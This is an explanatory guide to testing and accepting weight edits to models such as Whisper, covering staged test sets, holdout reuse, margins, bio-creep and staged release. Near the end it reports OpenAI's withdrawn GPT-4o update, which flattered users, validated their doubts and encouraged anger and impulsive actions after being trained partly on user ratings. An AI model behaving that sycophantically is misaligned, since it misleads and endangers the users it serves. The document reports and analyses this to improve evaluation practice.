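1. Make the edits in the way that engineers will make them in practice, whether one at a time, in weekly groups or all at once.
2. Measure perplexity on 50 sentences after every edit or group, and save the weights at regular intervals. If perplexity jumps, return to the last good copy and try the latest edit on its own.
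3. After 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 edits, ask freely about a sample of the earliest edits, a sample of the latest and a fixed set of unrelated facts. For edits made in one batch, compare separate models with batches of these sizes.
4. At the same points, run mathematics problems with written working, an instruction-following test, long replies to real prompts and a multiple-choice benchmark.
5. Run the conduct set before editing, after 100 edits and at the end.
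6. If the edits are sequential, repeat the whole sequence in a different order. If the model fails after 400 edits in one order and 90 in another, a few particular edits may be responsible, and leaving them out could save the rest.

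## Choosing the sets and deciding whether to accept the edit

The test plans for edited language models assume the engineer has already chosen an edit. Before that, there are usually many candidates. Zolkepli, for example, trained 66 versions of Whisper, and few teams could run every kind of test on that many models.

### The order of tests

Suppose an engineer has 60 candidate edits to Whisper. LibriSpeech test-clean lasts about 5.3 hours, a noise series made from it at five levels lasts about 27 hours, and the evaluator also has a one-hour targeted set and ten hours of meetings. Running everything on every candidate would mean processing about 2,600 hours of audio. Testing in stages reduces this to about 450 hours:

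1. Check on development recordings that each candidate fixes the fault, and run the clean set on all 60.
2. Run the targeted set on those that survive, perhaps 20.
3. Run the noise series and the meetings on three finalists.

The limit at the first stage should be loose. The clean set is good at finding badly damaged models, such as the version of Whisper in which Wang and colleagues trained the whole decoder, but a difference of a few hundredths of a point is a poor reason to drop a candidate. The finalists should also differ from one another, because three edits with nearly the same settings are likely to fail in the same way.

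| Set | Damage it shows | Damage it can hide | Cost | When to skip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed clean | Broad failure | Damage to faint speech, other languages and hard inputs | Low | Never |
| Targeted | Loss of the suppressed output, damage to close neighbours | Anything nobody thought of | Low to run, but somebody has to write it | Rarely; a set written for a similar edit may do |
| Noisy | Lower tolerance of noise or misspelling | Changes in the handling of hesitation, overlap and real microphones | Moderate, rising with the number of levels | When all real inputs are clean, as in a recording studio |
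| Spontaneous | Damage in ordinary use, including kinds nobody expected | Rare failures, and the cause of a loss | High, because of transcription and privacy | For a prototype without users |

### Why tuning sets cannot judge the edit

Choosing the edit with the best measured score favours edits whose sampling errors happen to be positive. Suppose 20 edits each have a true loss of one point, and the standard error of each measured change is 0.84 points, as in the earlier example with 1,000 questions. If the sampling errors were independent, the best of the 20 would on average appear to gain about 0.6 points. Edits tested on the same questions have correlated errors, so the bias is usually smaller, but it still makes the chosen edit look better than it is.

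The bias can grow when each result influences the next attempt. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* with 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. They split the records into a training half and a holdout half, kept only the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. No classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout half because checking each attribute against that half had fitted the classifier to it.

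A stress set becomes a probe set in the same way. An engineer runs an edit on AMI, sees more deletions, lowers the learning rate and tries again. After ten rounds, the edit is tuned to those meetings, even if no AMI recording was in the training data. This can happen in careful work too. Paudel chose settings on validation data, but seems to have begun the search that led to the duration correction because a random edit did well on the test sentences. The correction's final score came from those same sentences.

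How much this matters in practice is uncertain. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a 2019 analysis of machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle that found little large-scale overfitting to test sets and attributed poor generalisation more to changes in the data. But it also cites work that often found overfitting when datasets had about 1,000 observations or fewer. Targeted sets are usually that small, so the risk of overfitting to them is higher than for a large clean set.

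### Keeping a sealed set

A sealed set is a test set that the evaluator never shows the engineers and saves for the final decision. Kaggle competitions are similar in that entrants see a public ranking based on one part of the test data, while a hidden part decides the final ranking. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), scores on the two parts are usually correlated, but an entrant who led the public ranking for a month could in theory finish last.

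Before anyone tunes on the stress sets, the evaluator can split each one in half, keeping all recordings of one speaker or conversation in the same half. Someone who did not make the edit should hold one half back from the engineers, write down the acceptance rule, run the base and edited models on it once, and tell the engineers only whether the edit passed.

If the edit fails and the engineers try again, they have already learned something from that single answer. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for medical software. Each test can pass or fail, and the engineers may respond differently to each history of results, so T rounds can lead to up to 2ᵀ − 1 different tests. With five rounds there are up to 31, so a simple correction would use a significance level of 0.16% for each test instead of 5%. Feng and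 colleagues consider this too strict because successive versions of a model tend to be similar. Their methods account for that similarity and, whenever a version succeeds, pass part of its error allowance on to later tests.

Dwork and colleagues proposed software that limits what a team can learn from the holdout data. When the training and holdout scores agree, the software confirms only that. Otherwise, it reports a holdout score with added noise. However, Feng and colleagues point out that the theoretical guarantees for such methods require immense datasets. A team that expects only a few attempts can more easily split the sealed recordings into several portions and open a new one for each attempt.

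### Combining the results

The results then have to lead to one decision about whether to accept the edit. The figures in this invented example are changes in WER in percentage points and, for simplicity, have no sampling error.

| Test set | Edit A | Edit B | Tolerance margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reading | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.2 |
| Speech in noise | −2.0 | +0.3 | 1.0 |
| Meetings | −1.6 | +0.4 | 1.0 |
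| Quiet speakers | +3.0 | +0.4 | 1.0 |
| Average | −0.1 | +0.3 | – |

Edit A has the better average, because its gains in noise and meetings cancel its loss for quiet speakers. Edit B is better if edits are judged by their worst set, but under that rule a one-point loss on clean speech counts the same as a one-point loss in heavy noise, even though on clean speech it might mean 50% more errors. The worst-set result also depends on chance. With ten sets and a standard error of 0.5 points on each, a harmless edit would on average show a loss of about 0.8 points on its worst set.

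A separate margin for each set avoids both problems, because Edit A then fails for quiet speakers and Edit B passes on every set. The average is still useful for ranking edits that have passed every margin.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes a rule of this kind used at Spotify. An A/B test gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. Spotify's rule recommends releasing a change only if at least one success measure improves significantly, every "guardrail" measure stays within its margin, no measure gets significantly worse, and the experiment itself passes its quality checks. For a weight edit, the success measure would be how often the target fault occurs, the guardrails would be scores on the clean and stress sets, and one quality check would be a second run of the base model.

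Requiring that nothing gets significantly worse may be too strict for a weight edit. On a very large test set, even a loss of a tenth of a point can be significant, and that loss might be acceptable if the edit removes most hallucinations. It seems better to report such a loss and reject the edit only if the loss exceeds the margin.

### False alarms

Suppose an edit does no harm, and the evaluator tests ten independent sets for a loss at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This chance is lower for related sets, such as the same recordings at ten noise levels.

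The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, so the result on each set has to be significant at the 0.5% level. This brings the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it makes real losses harder to detect. A loss that a test on one set would detect 80% of the time at the 5% level is detected only 46% of the time at the 0.5% level.

One solution is to keep the 5% level and, after an alarm, test again on fresh recordings of the same kind. If the second sample is twice as large and the evaluator counts only losses that appear both times, the chance of a false alarm across ten sets is about 2.5%. The evaluator would still detect the real loss about 78% of the time.

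Another solution is to set a tolerance margin and accept the edit only if tests show that its loss is below the margin on every set. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that the significance level of these tests needs no correction for the number of tests. If an edit's loss exceeds the margin for quiet speakers, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, however many other tests it has to pass.

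A harmless edit may fail if it has to pass every set. If each set is large enough to give a harmless edit an 80% chance of passing, its chance of passing ten independent sets is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For an 80% chance overall, it needs about a 98% chance of passing each set. With a margin of one percentage point and a flip rate of 7%, that takes about 9,600 questions per set instead of 4,330. A team that can't run that many questions should choose fewer sets or wider margins before testing, because dropping sets after seeing the results could hide the side effects they were meant to find.

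### Weighing a benefit against a loss

A benefit and a loss are easier to compare when both are expressed as events in real use. Suppose that in 10,000 calls, an edit prevents 10 invented sentences but deletes 25 short remarks that the base model would have transcribed. The edit is worthwhile if an invented sentence does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a missing remark. That may be true for a searchable archive of meetings, but it may not be for medical records, where the missing remark could be a patient's "no" to a question about allergies.

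The evaluator should also check whether a simpler change could achieve the same trade-off. If adjusting Whisper's no-speech threshold gives the unedited model the same balance of invented and missed words, the team doesn't need to edit the weights. Correcting faulty data may also help more than an edit. When Paudel rebuilt outdated pronunciation labels and continued training, the phoneme error rate on Nepali validation data fell from 7.06% to 3.96%, a larger improvement than any of the edits produced.

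The engineer who made the edit shouldn't set the margins alone, because wide margins make it easier to get the edit accepted. The people responsible for the product should set them before testing, with advice from those the errors would affect, such as clinicians, call-centre staff or people with speech disorders. Schultzberg and colleagues suggest that a company can require certain measures in every test and let engineers choose the rest. A large benefit for most users shouldn't excuse a loss beyond the margin for a particular group.

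Small accepted losses can also add up over a series of edits. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. They simulated a diagnostic program with a margin of five points for both sensitivity (the share of ill people it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). Each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the measures switching each time. Every version was within the margin of the one before, but after 20 versions both measures would have fallen by 12.5 points.

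Comparing each version only with the original prevents such a decline below the starting point, but later versions can still lose earlier improvements. In the simulations, requiring each version to be acceptable against all previously approved versions controlled the problem. An evaluator who stores every accepted model's outputs on the fixed sets can make these comparisons without rerunning the old models.

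### What to report

Another person should be able to repeat both the tests and the judgement. That requires:

- both sets of weights, or the base model's exact version and the code, data and random seed that produced the edit;
- the software, numerical precision, decoding settings, prompts and normaliser;
- the source and size of each test set, how the evaluator chose its items, and every earlier use of it for tuning or selection;
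- the number of candidates, including those that failed;
- the margins, who set them and when;
- for each set, both models' scores, the interval for the difference, and the flips in each direction, with deletions and insertions listed separately for speech;
- the results of control edits and repeated runs;
- both models' raw outputs, where privacy allows;
- the final decision, who made it, and any objections.

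Readers can't judge a winning score without knowing how many candidates there were. If the recordings are private, an outside evaluator can run the tests and publish the results.

### Staged release

Even careful tests cover only a sample of real inputs, so an accepted edit should reach users gradually. A company can first run the base and edited models on the same calls and give users only the base model's transcripts. It can then use the edited model for 1% of calls, then 10%, then all of them, while keeping the base weights ready in case it has to switch back. It should decide in advance which results would stop the release.

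Small rollout stages are slow to reveal rare faults. If a company handles 100,000 calls a day and the edited model processes 1% of them, a fault that affects one call in 10,000 will appear about once every ten days. It takes about 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Complaints won't reveal every fault, because someone reading a transcript can't tell that a remark is missing, so staff need to compare a sample of transcripts with the audio.

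### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, because the new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. The case is relevant here because the update had passed several kinds of test before release. It is weak evidence of how often weight edits cause such damage, since the model was retrained rather than given a small edit.

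OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations, which ran on prepared prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly "off", but no formal test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

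The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI tried to reduce it by changing the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

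The A/B test was probably a weaker check than it seemed. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test also used such ratings, so the company was judging the model partly by what it had trained the model to get. Releasing the update more slowly with the same measures might not have helped much.

OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but it believes that combining them may have caused the problem. Engineers who merge several weight edits face a similar risk and need to test the merged model. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a release, even when the A/B results look good. For a weight edit, the acceptance rule could let an expert's doubt delay release until someone has written and run a test for the suspected problem.

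### Similar cases in 2026

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes another unexpected change. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, the company unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The company applied the reward only to that personality, yet during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in responses without the personality.

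Complaints from users and staff revealed the problem, not a failed evaluation. This case also involved extensive training rather than an edit, but the side effect spread beyond the training's intended scope, much as an edit's can. A simple check might have found it earlier. The evaluator gives the models from before and after training the same prompts and lists the words whose frequency changed most, so nobody has to think of looking for goblins beforehand.

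Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to its programming assistant in March and April 2026, none of which altered the model's weights. One was an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal tests showed no regressions, but after release, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after introducing it. It now plans broader tests, longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable.

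The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It had the same trouble during an earlier series of faults, described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). A team can trace a complaint to its cause more easily if it releases weight edits one at a time and records which version produced each output.
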